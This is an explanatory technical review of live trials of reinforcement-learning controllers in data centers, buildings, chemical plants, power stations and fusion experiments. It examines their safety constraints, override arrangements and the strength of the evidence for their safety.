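The trials ran from January to December 2024 in two rooms that served a large video-sharing website. The data center's operator first let the policy control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Although the team had done no experiments during training, each expansion was a form of exploration, since nobody had seen the policy run that many units before. While it controlled four units out of 11, the other seven remained under PID control and could make up for some of its mistakes, but once it controlled the whole room, there were no PID-controlled units left to do this.

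The team measured savings by dividing the energy use of the cooling units by that of the servers. This ratio fell by 14% to 18% when the policy controlled four units, by 16% when it controlled six, and by 20% to 21% when it controlled all of them. But the cooling units use little of a data center's energy. In the first room the ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4%, so the saving was about 1% of the servers' energy. The policy also tended to open the water valves slightly more, which could have shifted some work to the chillers. In two before-and-after tests, the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable, but the paper doesn't report the chillers' power use.

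The team reports no violations of the 25 °C cold-aisle limit or other operating constraints in more than 2,000 hours. In a 48-hour comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler than under PID control, so the policy was not saving energy by letting them warm up. When the load on one rack dropped and rose sharply, a cooling unit under the policy adjusted promptly, while one under PID control barely reacted.

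The paper says much less about what would have happened if the policy had failed. Before using a policy, the team evaluated it on recorded data and inspected its commands without carrying them out. During the trials, a server in the data center read the sensors every five minutes and sent commands straight to the cooling units. The paper describes no automatic fallback controller, conditions for taking the policy out of service or procedure for an operator to override it, and it doesn't say whether anyone ever intervened. The team switched rooms between the policy and PID control to compare them, so handing control back was possible, but the paper doesn't say how long this took or who could order it. Google's 2018 posts list several such safeguards but don't say how often they were used.

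### Methods that broke the limit on test systems

The commercial site was unsuitable for testing riskier methods, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. Their own policy never exceeded the limit, while two competing methods used less energy but exceeded it. One, CCA, was designed to learn by interacting with a simulator, but the team had to train it on records instead. The other, Conservative Q-Learning, was designed to learn from records. It estimates the value of unfamiliar actions cautiously, but this did not keep the temperature within the limit.

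In a related test on a 21-server system at the same Tsinghua University institute, Geng, Sun and colleagues (2024, *TESLA*) tried TSRL, the offline method on which Zhan and colleagues based theirs, and an adapted version of Lazic and colleagues' Google method. In 12-hour runs at three loads, TSRL exceeded the 22 °C limit 17% to 40% of the time and the adapted Google method 22% to 25% of the time.

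Both methods chose a setpoint for the cooling unit's own PID loop. Whenever the setpoint was well above the current air temperature, the loop nearly stopped cooling, and the cold aisle warmed by about 1 °C a minute. Once cooling resumed, the aisle cooled only half as fast as it had warmed. When the adapted Google method could find no acceptable setpoint, it fell back to the lowest one, 20 °C, but by then the aisle was too close to its temperature limit for this to stop the rise in time. The Simplex architecture is meant to prevent such late switching.

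Geng and colleagues' own controller adds a penalty for interrupting the cooling and accounts for its recent prediction errors. It stayed within the limit in all three tests and used 10% less energy on average than a fixed setpoint of 23 °C. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lazic and colleagues, whose original controller ran fans and valves directly and aimed at a target temperature. The adapted version chose the highest setpoint it predicted would stay within the limit, so even small prediction errors could cause it to exceed the limit.

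### What zero violations can show

If violations occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 2,000 hours without a violation, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper bound of 0.0015 violations an hour, or about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials are consistent with both a policy that never breaks the limit and one that breaks it every couple of months. The policy would have to run for three years without a violation to bring the bound down to one a year.

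There is less evidence about the policy when it controlled every cooling unit. Its longest such runs lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other. By the rule, those 79 hours are consistent with a rate as high as one violation every 26 hours. Three hours of random exploration without a violation are consistent with a rate as high as one an hour. The argument that Lazic and colleagues' exploration was safe therefore depends almost entirely on the range and step limits.

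The hours were probably not independent either. The two rooms share a site and sometimes ran the policy at the same time, so a failure of the chilled-water supply could have affected both. If the total counts each room's hours separately and all of them overlapped, only about 1,000 hours would be independent, and the bound for such a shared failure would double to 26 a year. The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The paper doesn't describe how the policy would respond to a failed cooling unit or a loss of chilled water, the events most likely to cause lasting damage.

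However, a violation does not necessarily cause damage. Some data centers allow air of up to 27 °C at the servers, so a brief reading of 25.5 °C would probably harm nothing. PID control isn't perfect either. It stayed within the limit during a 14-day comparison with the policy, but two weeks are too short to establish which is safer.

### Testing policies in a digital twin first

A digital twin is a software model of a particular plant, continually updated with sensor data. It could let engineers test a policy under far more conditions than a live trial allows. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes simulating each action in a twin before carrying it out, partly to catch effects that simpler optimization models omit, such as brief temperature swings and the time coolant flow takes to settle.

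*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, by researchers at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, describes a complete design. The software updates the twin with new readings, collects proposed actions from several policies and simulates each one. It replaces any action that would break a limit with the nearest safe one. An expert can then approve the chosen action, change it or switch to a conservative policy. In tests on the twin, not in the data center, the best policy saved 4.09% of the cooling system's energy compared with conventional rules and kept temperature and humidity within the permitted ranges. The team also trained the policies in that twin, so an error in the twin could mislead a policy during training and then hide the resulting fault during testing.

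The twin matched the plant's records well, with average errors between 0.5% and 2.9% for the main temperatures, loads and power readings. The theory that the DCVerse team cites is more demanding. Part of its bound on the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and in the real plant is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\alpha$ the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, across every state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in Zhan and colleagues' work, this comes to $19{,}800\,\alpha R_{\max}$. No policy can earn more than $100 R_{\max}$ in total, so the bound is useless once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.005. A low average error doesn't establish that the largest error is that small, particularly in the dangerous states that plant records lack.

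Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modeled the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They estimate that better settings would have saved 27.8% of its cooling energy in 2023, even with limits on how much the water's flow and temperature could change in ten minutes. In nine ten-minute periods, the returning water was warmer than their 42 °C constraint, by up to 0.9 °C, though still below the equipment limit of 45 °C. They attribute this to pumps already running at full capacity. But this never happened without the limits on the rate of change, so slower adjustment probably contributed.

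Much of the saving would come from reducing a safety margin, because Frontier's pumps were moving 2.9 times the model's minimum safe flow. That extra flow also protects against errors in the model. Jadhav and Liu checked the model against steady conditions and say it still needs testing during rapid changes in load, when a thin margin would matter most. They also plan a live pilot.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning controllers for mobile networks, warns that small errors in a digital twin can build up over a sequence of decisions and that a policy may learn to exploit them. A twin can therefore match each measurement well and still predict a policy's performance poorly. The survey recommends testing whether the twin is accurate enough for the decisions it has to support.

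*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) proves that recorded data cannot certify a twin as correct without strong assumptions, for example that nothing unrecorded influenced both the actions and the results. Suppose operators speed up the fans whenever they hear that a large computing job is coming, but nobody records the warnings. In the records, warmer air will often follow faster fans. A twin could reproduce this pattern perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when a policy speeds up the fans for another reason. The paper proposes searching for specific cases in which the twin is wrong, and gives a statistical test that works even with such hidden influences.

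Random exploration avoids this problem because hidden factors don't influence which actions are taken. A few hours of Lazic and colleagues' random walk could therefore test a twin's predictions in a way that years of ordinary records cannot, but only within the range of settings that the engineers already consider safe.

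## Live trials in commercial buildings: constraints, overrides and what went wrong

The random walk in Google's data center lasted three hours, but Luo and colleagues let a learning controller experiment for three months at two commercial sites while people used the buildings. One site was a university, where a chiller plant cooled several campus buildings. The other was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the controller had to learn on the real ones. Much of their paper is about how hard it was to specify what the controller must not do.

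### From 100,000 candidates to one command

Every five minutes the program generated about 100,000 candidate actions, each a list of 12 settings. Most candidates differed only slightly from the current settings, and a few differed a lot. The program built each list one setting at a time and dropped the list as soon as a setting broke an action constraint. Without this pruning, even a coarse grid of four values per continuous setting would have produced around 10 million combinations, too many to evaluate in the minute or so before the readings went out of date.

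Ten neural networks then predicted what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the plant's average power use and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited readings would reach. The networks had the same design and learned from the same data, but they started from different random values and received the data in a different order. For each candidate $a$ in state $s$, the program calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten predictions. It kept the candidate only if every reading with an upper limit $u$ satisfied

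$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Suppose that the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and that three candidates remain after the action constraints.

| Candidate | Predicted water temperature | Standard deviation | Sum | Predicted power | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 °F | 0.5 °F | 44.7 °F | 300 kW | 5 kW |
| B | 44.2 °F | 1.0 °F | 45.2 °F | 280 kW | 5 kW |
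| C | 43.5 °F | 0.8 °F | 44.3 °F | 305 kW | 20 kW |

The filter removes B, although B has the same predicted temperature as A and would use the least power. In 95% of decisions the program then adds the standard deviation to the predicted power and picks the lowest total, which is A, at 305 kW against 325 kW for C. In the other 5% it explores by subtracting the standard deviation, which gives 295 kW for A and 285 kW for C, and choosing at random with better odds for lower values. C is then the more likely choice, because it might use less power than predicted.

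During exploration, the program therefore favors settings whose energy use is uncertain, but it always penalizes uncertainty about whether a setting would stay within a limit. As with SafeOpt, it can move closer to a limit only as data from nearby settings make its predictions more certain.

### What ten networks can miss

Networks trained this way tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where they have to extrapolate, so their disagreement is an easily computed warning of unfamiliar conditions, but not a measured error rate. Even if the prediction errors were normally distributed with exactly the ensemble's standard deviation, a candidate right at the filter's boundary would exceed the limit 16% of the time. A program that saves energy by making the water warmer will often be near that boundary.

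The size of the search makes the problem worse. If the filter wrongly passed only one candidate in 10,000, about ten unsafe ones would survive each round, and the program would choose one of them whenever it had the lowest predicted power use. Luo and colleagues say the filter works only if the predictions are correct. This dependence on predictions was acceptable for comfort limits because the buildings could tolerate a small amount of violation. The building management system, which passes commands to the equipment, also ran its own safety checks and could alter an action, much like the local layer among Google's eight safeguards.

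### Two trials of three months

The program and a conventional rule-based controller supplied by Trane ran each plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that the state in which one controller left the plant would not skew the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The program used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% figure to the university and counts the trials as two experiments, not a lasting rollout.

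This comparison is stronger than the before-and-after figure from Google's data centers, because both controllers faced much the same weather and equipment. It may understate the savings at a typical site, since Trane's rules had been tuned before the trial. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water and cut their power use by more than the towers added. The program saved least in hot weather with a high load, when the machines were already close to full capacity and a wrong setting would leave the least spare cooling to recover with.

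A chart covering one of the two sites shows that the learning controller met most observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them until the engineers revised them. The comparison suggests that the learning controller was no worse than the rules in everyday operation. But an excess of 0.1 °F counts the same as one of 5 °F in a violation rate, which is also a poor measure of rare, serious failures.

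The trials contained less exploration than one might expect from their length. The program ran on alternate days for three months and explored in 5% of its 288 daily decisions, so it took about 650 exploratory actions at each site. If none of them caused lasting harm, the results from one site would rule out only risks of such harm above roughly 1 in 220 per exploratory action, at 95% confidence.

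### Constraints that nobody had written down

The program had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Facility managers can judge whether a situation is acceptable when they see it, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance as a set of inequalities. They worked with Trane and the research team to write the list for the trial, and kept revising it.

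Some individual limits were complicated. One temperature limit rose or fell in a straight line as another reading changed, with a 3-degree allowance and a cap. For example, the line for the maximum supply water temperature might fall from 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside to 44 °F when it is 80 °F outside. At 70 °F outside, the line gives 47 °F, and the allowance raises the limit to 50 °F. The managers could also change the values that defined the line.

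Constraints that were individually reasonable sometimes combined to leave no legal action. Suppose one constraint lets a setpoint change by at most 1 °F per step, while another requires a setpoint of 44 °F or less at high load. If the load jumps while the setpoint is 47 °F, every change the first constraint permits violates the second. When the real program found no legal action, it returned control to the conventional rules, and the engineers had to work out which constraints conflicted.

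The engineers also compared the two controllers' decisions to find constraints that were too tight. Several times, the conventional rules had taken an action that the learning controller would have chosen but was not allowed to take. The engineers relaxed those constraints. This was sensible, but it treated the conventional rules' actions as evidence of what was safe, and the learning controller might combine the newly allowed actions in ways the conventional rules never had.

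Constraints that are too tight are fairly easy to notice, because the program runs out of actions or saves less energy. A missing constraint may cause no trouble until the optimizer saves energy by doing something the constraint would have prohibited. Errors in the data can have the same effect as a missing constraint. The team found that some sensors used different units from the limits in the constraints. If an upper limit of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20 °C (68 °F) will appear to be well below it. The team also found sensors stuck at one value. Their checklist of such faults made preparing the second site much quicker.

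### Networks that ignored their own actions

Networks trained on the old controller's records often made predictions that did not depend on the action being considered. This fault makes the filter less reliable as well as reducing energy savings. If a network predicts the same temperature whatever the setpoint, the filter will pass or reject safe and dangerous setpoints alike. All ten networks may share the fault because they learned from the same repetitive records.

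Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem either, because a network could predict the old records well while ignoring the actions. Luo and colleagues therefore tested how the predictions changed when they altered one action and held everything else fixed. At a load of about 200 tons, running two chillers takes more power than running one, but at 800 tons it takes less. A network that had learned the action's effect should predict both. The team drew up a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and past data. They combined the results into a single score, which became the main test for deploying a new model.

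To improve the score, the researchers cut the inputs from 176 readings to 50 and used different sets of inputs for different predictions. They accepted less accurate predictions on the records to get networks that responded properly to actions. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected power use. To fix this, the researchers trained them only on data from periods when the program was in control, although the conventional rules had produced about ten times as much data.

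Exploration was useful for safety as well as savings, because the same networks supplied the filter's predictions. Facilities are still reluctant to allow much of it. Engineers have to negotiate the exploration schedule with the facility, which often wants the program to start saving energy sooner, according to *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a paper that shares several authors with the trials. Chervonyi and colleagues built a simulator partly for this reason and checked it against data from a large cooling plant. But the simulator's chiller equations assume a steady state, so it may be least reliable during the sudden changes that matter most for safety.

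### A setpoint that relied on a faulty sensor

Temperature sensors drift over time. During the trials, a chiller's outlet sensor sometimes read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, although the two measured nearly the same water. The 45 °F limit applied to the main sensor. When the chiller held its own reading at 45 °F, the main sensor showed only 43 °F. The program learned that it could raise the chiller's setpoint to 47 °F and bring the main reading up to exactly 45 °F.

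Luo and colleagues list this among the program's improvements. If the main sensor was right, it was one, because the conventional setpoint had been making the water colder than necessary. But no one can tell from the two readings alone which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F, above its intended limit, even though it passed every software check. The action constraint would not have prevented this, because it allowed chiller setpoints up to 52 °F.

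Repairs could also cause trouble. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F would start to produce water that the main sensor also measured at 47 °F. The program retrained every day, but it might need more than a day of new data to unlearn the old difference between the sensors. One of the team's charts shows this difference jumping after a recalibration. Chillers also lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it when someone cleans them, and during the trials the engineers made several changes to the software that turned the program's actions into equipment commands. With so much changing, the team could not test which of their remedies had helped.

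### The two-hour rule for chillers

Most of the program's actions take effect within 5 to 15 minutes, so a 15-minute prediction was enough to judge them. Stopping a chiller has much longer consequences because the sites have a two-hour rule against frequent switching. Before stopping one, the program would have to predict whether the other chillers could carry the load for the next two hours, or 24 decisions.

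Suppose three chillers can each supply 400 tons of cooling, and the load rises steadily from 750 tons at 1:00 to 900 tons at 2:00. A 15-minute prediction shows a load of about 788 tons at 1:15, so stopping the third chiller looks safe because the other two can supply 800 tons. But the shortage begins at 1:20, and the rule keeps the third chiller off until 3:00.

The team used hand-written rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to choose how many chillers to run. The neural networks then chose the other settings for that number of chillers. The program did not control the order in which the chillers took turns, because that order changes only every few weeks and has to balance their running hours. The savings of 9% and 13% therefore came from a hybrid controller in which the rules made the decision that was hardest to reverse, the number of chillers to run.

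*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tries to return such decisions to learning programs by using separate agents for actions that can change often and actions that can change only every few hours. In a simulated plant, this saved energy compared with existing methods and kept the chillers within safe bounds. The slow agent works on a suitable time scale, but on a real plant it would have far fewer examples to learn from, at most 4,380 a year if it made one decision every two hours.

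### Who could switch the program off

Trane's rules ran the plants until an operator flipped the enable switch. After that, the program automatically gave up control if it violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting constraints. Either the research team or Trane could also switch it off if uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the enable switch again before the program could resume.

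Requiring a person to restore control loses some energy savings, but it gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong and keeps the system from switching back and forth between the two controllers. The stops were also unlikely to bias the program in the way research on safe interruptibility warns about, because its networks trained on periods when the program was in control and looked only 15 minutes ahead.

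The first automatic exit, like Google's failover, responds to a violation that has already happened. Alternating the controllers produced about 90 planned handovers at each site, which is good evidence that the conventional rules could take over a plant in normal condition. An unplanned exit is harder because the rules may have to take over a plant that is already too warm or has a faulty sensor. Luo and colleagues mention that some exits led them to problems in the data, but they do not report the number of exits or how quickly the plant recovered. Discarding the two hours of data after each handover made the energy comparison fairer, but it also removed the period when a rough handover would have affected energy use.

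### Learning in occupied houses

A house has simpler equipment than a campus but no plant operator. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares a month-long trial of a reinforcement learner in an occupied house in Indiana with a trial of model-predictive control in the same house two winters earlier. Both programs chose a heat pump's thermostat setpoint once an hour.

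The learner used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint, and model-predictive control used 18.1% less, but the 95% confidence intervals (2.6% to 38.4% and 4.4% to 30.9%) were too wide to show which saved more. Much of the learner's saving came from keeping the house colder. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the learner saved 8.0% and model-predictive control saved 11.3%. The house averaged 18.3 °C under the learner, 1.2 °C below what the occupants wanted, and they reported discomfort three times, beginning on the second day.

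A fixed rule prevented the learning program from applying any setpoint below 17 °C. This limited how cold the program could set the house, but it could not have kept the house warm if the heat pump had failed. The rule was still valuable because the program's model of the house was partly wrong. During the month, one of the model's parameters drifted to a value that meant sunshine cooled the house. The program saved energy anyway, so the savings were not evidence that its model was accurate.

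Faults in the communication and measurement systems interrupted the learner five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues also warn that a command can be lost but logged as executed. If the lost command was for more heat, the house stays cold and the program learns that heating has little effect. They recommend that the program read the setpoint back from the thermostat before it learns from the result. They also cite a comparison of several controllers in a commercial test building, where failures frequently came from communication errors and other operational problems rather than the control algorithms.

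Another approach is to finish training a policy before it controls a real house. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a digital twin of an occupied house, then let it run the real heating for part of a season without further learning. The policy adjusted the heating water temperature and the circuit valves, and it kept the rooms within their comfort limits. The heavy floor gives a policy time to correct small mistakes but also stores heat, so a room can keep warming after the policy has closed the valve.

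### Hotels, offices and a controller still in shadow mode

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a two-month trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a building that uses its own structure to store heat and cold. In simulation, their learning controller held the temperature as well as an ideal model-predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, it held the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. These results are compatible because rule-based controllers are much easier to beat than a controller with a perfect model. *Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments* (2022) draws on experiments with several data-driven methods in lecture halls, apartments and a hospital surgery center.

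A system for two hotels shows how cautious engineers can still be in late 2026. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for the chilled-water valves in the units that cool individual rooms and supply air to the building. So far it has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units. After replaying 60 days of data, the team judged the controller fit to take over, but they say only an active pilot can show whether it outperforms the existing one.

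They trained the first version in a model built from the building's records. The old controller had opened the valves when rooms were hot, so on some units the model linked open valves with hot rooms and missed their cooling effect. On most units, the valve had no influence in the model. The networks at the commercial sites had the same fault, although the building and method were different. The second version learns every night from recorded operation and stays close to the policy already in use.

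The team also removed the reward's bonus for using less energy than a target, because it would have encouraged the program to close the valves and let the rooms get hot. They kept only the penalty for using more than the target.

Several safeguards contain no learned parts. One keeps each command within 10 percentage points of the last command the equipment received, whichever controller sent it. This makes handovers between controllers smoother, but a valve needs at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. Other code checks incoming data and limits how much one corrupt reading can change the forecasting model. It would protect less against slow sensor drift, in which every reading looks plausible.

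The software can move a unit from shadow mode to active control after five hours if it predicts violations less than 40% of the time, and it withdraws control if the measured rate reaches 60%. A separate register must also list the unit as live before it can receive commands. Ali and colleagues' thresholds could suit only violations that do no lasting harm, such as a room that is slightly too warm. A safeguard against equipment damage would have to act before the first violation.

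### How many studies leave simulation

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found 2,892 papers on using the two methods to heat and cool buildings, of which only 4% were field demonstrations. Of the 80 field papers on commercial buildings, 69 used model-predictive control and 11 used reinforcement learning. Those 11 papers reported 20 tests. Three more field papers used reinforcement learning in homes. Wang and Hong's survey, which put the share of real-building studies at 11%, covered only 77 papers, all on reinforcement learning.

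Most of the reinforcement-learning trials handled limits by adding penalties to the reward, and many explored by occasionally taking a random action. Khabbazi and colleagues write that all of the trials first trained their programs in a simulator, but Mulayim and colleagues list a 2016 experiment in a Belgian test room where the program learned entirely from 15 days on the real equipment. Either way, few trials tested learning from scratch on a working building.

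According to the review, 71% of the field demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Among the commercial tests that reported their length, 46% lasted less than a week and only 27% lasted a month or more. Short tests tend to exaggerate savings, because a program can use up heat stored in the building's structure and leave the next controller to replace it. They are even weaker evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, a week without a serious failure rules out only failure rates above about three a week.

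Many trials also cover only part of a building. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) found that only 34 of the 80 commercial papers reported controlling a whole building. They simulated a program that heated a quarter of a building during five cold days. The program cut its zone's heating cost by 18% by letting the zone get colder. But heat flowed in from the rest of the building, which then needed more heating, so the whole building saved only 1.5%. If the controlled rooms are entirely surrounded by others, none of the apparent saving is real.

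The same flow of heat can make a program look safer than it is. In the simulated building, heat kept flowing into the zone under test from next door, where the conventional controller was running. In a small trial, the same effect would warm rooms that a program had let get too cold, but that heat would no longer be available once the program controlled the whole building.

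## Live trials in industry: chemical plants, power stations and fusion experiments

A room that gets too cold usually recovers within hours, but a mistake in a distillation column can spoil a day's product, one in a coal-fired boiler can shut down a power station, and one in a large fusion machine could melt part of its wall. Engineers have still tried learning programs on all three kinds of plant, after doing almost all of the trial and error with simulators and old records.

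### A distillation column run by a policy from a simulator

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a plant in Japan owned by the chemical company JSR, one column separated two substances with similar boiling points, using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt it by suddenly changing the outdoor temperature. Neither PID loops nor the model-based software that chooses their setpoints could control it, so experienced operators set the valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, announced jointly with JSR that a reinforcement-learning program had operated these valves for 35 consecutive days.

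The project took 18 months. Engineers built a simulator from the column's design data, where the program learned its policy. They then tested the policy on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they gave it live readings and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the column, through the plant's existing control system, only after these checks. They kept the interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

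Asking what the policy would have done during past problems is useful because a policy can perform well on average and still respond badly to a rare event. As in shadow mode, though, the column did not carry out the commands, so this part of the check relied on the simulator and the operators' judgment.

Operators monitored the column during the trial, but the announcement doesn't say who could switch the policy off. No automatic controller had been able to do the job, so the operators were presumably the fallback. People who rarely set the valves may lose the skill, whereas a conventional controller works as well after a year of disuse as it did before. The companies present the end of round-the-clock manual control as a safety benefit because it reduces human error, but it could also make it harder for operators to take over manually.

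According to the two companies, the column produced only goods fit for sale and needed "basically" no human intervention, so there may have been a few interventions. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a serious failure are consistent with a rate as high as one every 12 days. The trial also ran only in January and February.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, by which time the oil company ENEOS had bought the JSR business that ran the column. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy had controlled the column for almost a year without any observed problems, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials, the new owner, formally adopted the policy. The longer record rules out only failure rates above about three a year, but it covers summer as well as winter. The policy also kept working after crews modified the plant during maintenance, which is some evidence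 that it did not depend on fine details of the equipment.

The policy used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did. The companies don't explain how they allowed for differences in weather or production.

Yokogawa (2025) describes a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated programs that use the same learning algorithm control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such units, an amine solution absorbs the acid gases, and steam then drives them out of the solution. The engineers again trained and tested the programs in a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. They extended the programs' control in three phases, reaching the core of the process last.

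Initial results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, with much less manual intervention, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Running with less amine may leave less spare capacity when the incoming gas is unusually acidic. The announcement doesn't say how often the treated gas missed its purity limits or whether any interlocks tripped.

### Coal-fired boilers: a program that gave advice

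Coal-fired power stations grind coal to powder and blow it with air into a furnace, which makes steam for a turbine. Operators have to adjust 70 to 100 valves and other controls so that the coal burns completely, while limiting pollution and keeping the pressure in the furnace below that of the outside air. Even a 0.5% improvement at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year, according to *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Zhan later led the data-center trials in China.

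The paper says that the team deployed DeepThermal at four Chinese power stations. Willems, Steckelmacher and colleagues list it among the rare examples of reinforcement learning moving into industry in *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network*. But DeepThermal only recommended changes. Its screen showed the current value of each setting with the recommended value underneath, and a human operator decided what to change, so operators could stop the system from affecting the plant by ignoring its recommendations.

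The team ruled out learning on the boilers because a bad policy could have disastrous consequences. They used offline reinforcement learning on one to two years of records, supplemented by a simulator that they also trained on those records. Since such a simulator can be wrong, they screened its output in two ways. They added small random errors to its inputs and discarded any prediction that changed too much. They then estimated how common each remaining situation was in the real records, and reduced the reward for uncommon ones:

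$$\hat r \leftarrow \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,\max(0,\; l_p-p_m)}$$

Here $p_m$ is the situation's estimated density in the records, $l_p$ is a threshold, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward.

The first check would fail if the simulator had learned to ignore a valve, as the networks at the commercial cooling sites did. The simulator's predictions would barely change with errors in the valve's setting, so they would pass as reliable. The second check helps only if the valve setting is unusual enough to lower the estimated density.

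The policy also had to keep its expected safety penalties within a budget. Zhan, Xu and colleagues combined the penalties for load, pressure and temperature into one weighted sum, so a policy could break the pressure limit more often if it broke the temperature limit less. The budget is a weak safeguard on its own, and the human operator was probably more important.

The protection that operators provided depended on how carefully they read the screen. The program optimized 30 to 50 combined settings, too many to think through individually every few minutes. The screen marked a setting yellow if it was moderately far from the policy's choice and red if it was very far. The colors drew attention to the largest proposed changes, which are also the most likely to take a boiler into unfamiliar conditions, but they did not show how confident the policy was. The paper doesn't report how many recommendations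 operators rejected, which would show how much they contributed to safety.

In six tests at two of the stations, each lasting one to two hours, combustion efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, measured from the starting value to the highest value reached. Efficiency fluctuates anyway, so the highest reading in an hour will usually exceed the first even if the advice has no effect. Several other signs of better combustion, such as cooler exhaust gas, improved at the same time, which makes a real gain more plausible. But the team did not compare the tests with similar hours in which operators worked without advice. The paper reports that all four stations operated safely.

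### Controlling a plasma 10,000 times a second

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Most tokamaks run in short pulses. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control all 19 coils of TCV, a small research tokamak in Switzerland.

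The policies learned entirely in a simulator, with about 5,000 copies running in parallel for one to three days. In each simulated pulse, the team varied properties it could not know exactly on the real machine, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. The policy couldn't see these values, so it had to learn to handle the whole range. The simulation stopped with a large negative reward if the plasma broke an operating limit or entered a region where the team knew the simulator to be inaccurate, which taught the policy to avoid both. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect simulator, but it works only for errors that engineers already know about.

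During training, the policy chose its coil voltages partly at random to explore. The team removed this randomness before using the policy on TCV and did no further training there. In each pulse, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time, which was 0.087 seconds in one of the experiments. The policy then raised the current, moved and stretched the plasma, and brought it back to a condition suitable for shutting down. Its errors averaged 0.62 kA in a current of up to 150 kA and 0.75 cm in shape, well within the team's targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. After the pulse, the team calculated the plasma's shape with software that the policy did not use.

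The policy controlled that plasma for about 0.9 seconds. At 10,000 decisions a second, it made some 9,000 decisions, about as many as a cooling controller on a five-minute cycle makes in a month. In another pulse, the plasma was so unstable that, without control, a small vertical movement would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds. No operator can take over that quickly, so although people can decide whether to run the next pulse, any protection during a pulse has to be automatic.

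Later work has extended the method. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation, at least three times faster training for new tasks, and new TCV experiments that support the simulated results. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that learned controllers on DIII-D, a larger machine in San Diego, reached their targets from the first pulse without extra tuning. Learned control is not yet routine, and *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), which tested another neural-network controller on TCV, lists routine operation as future work.

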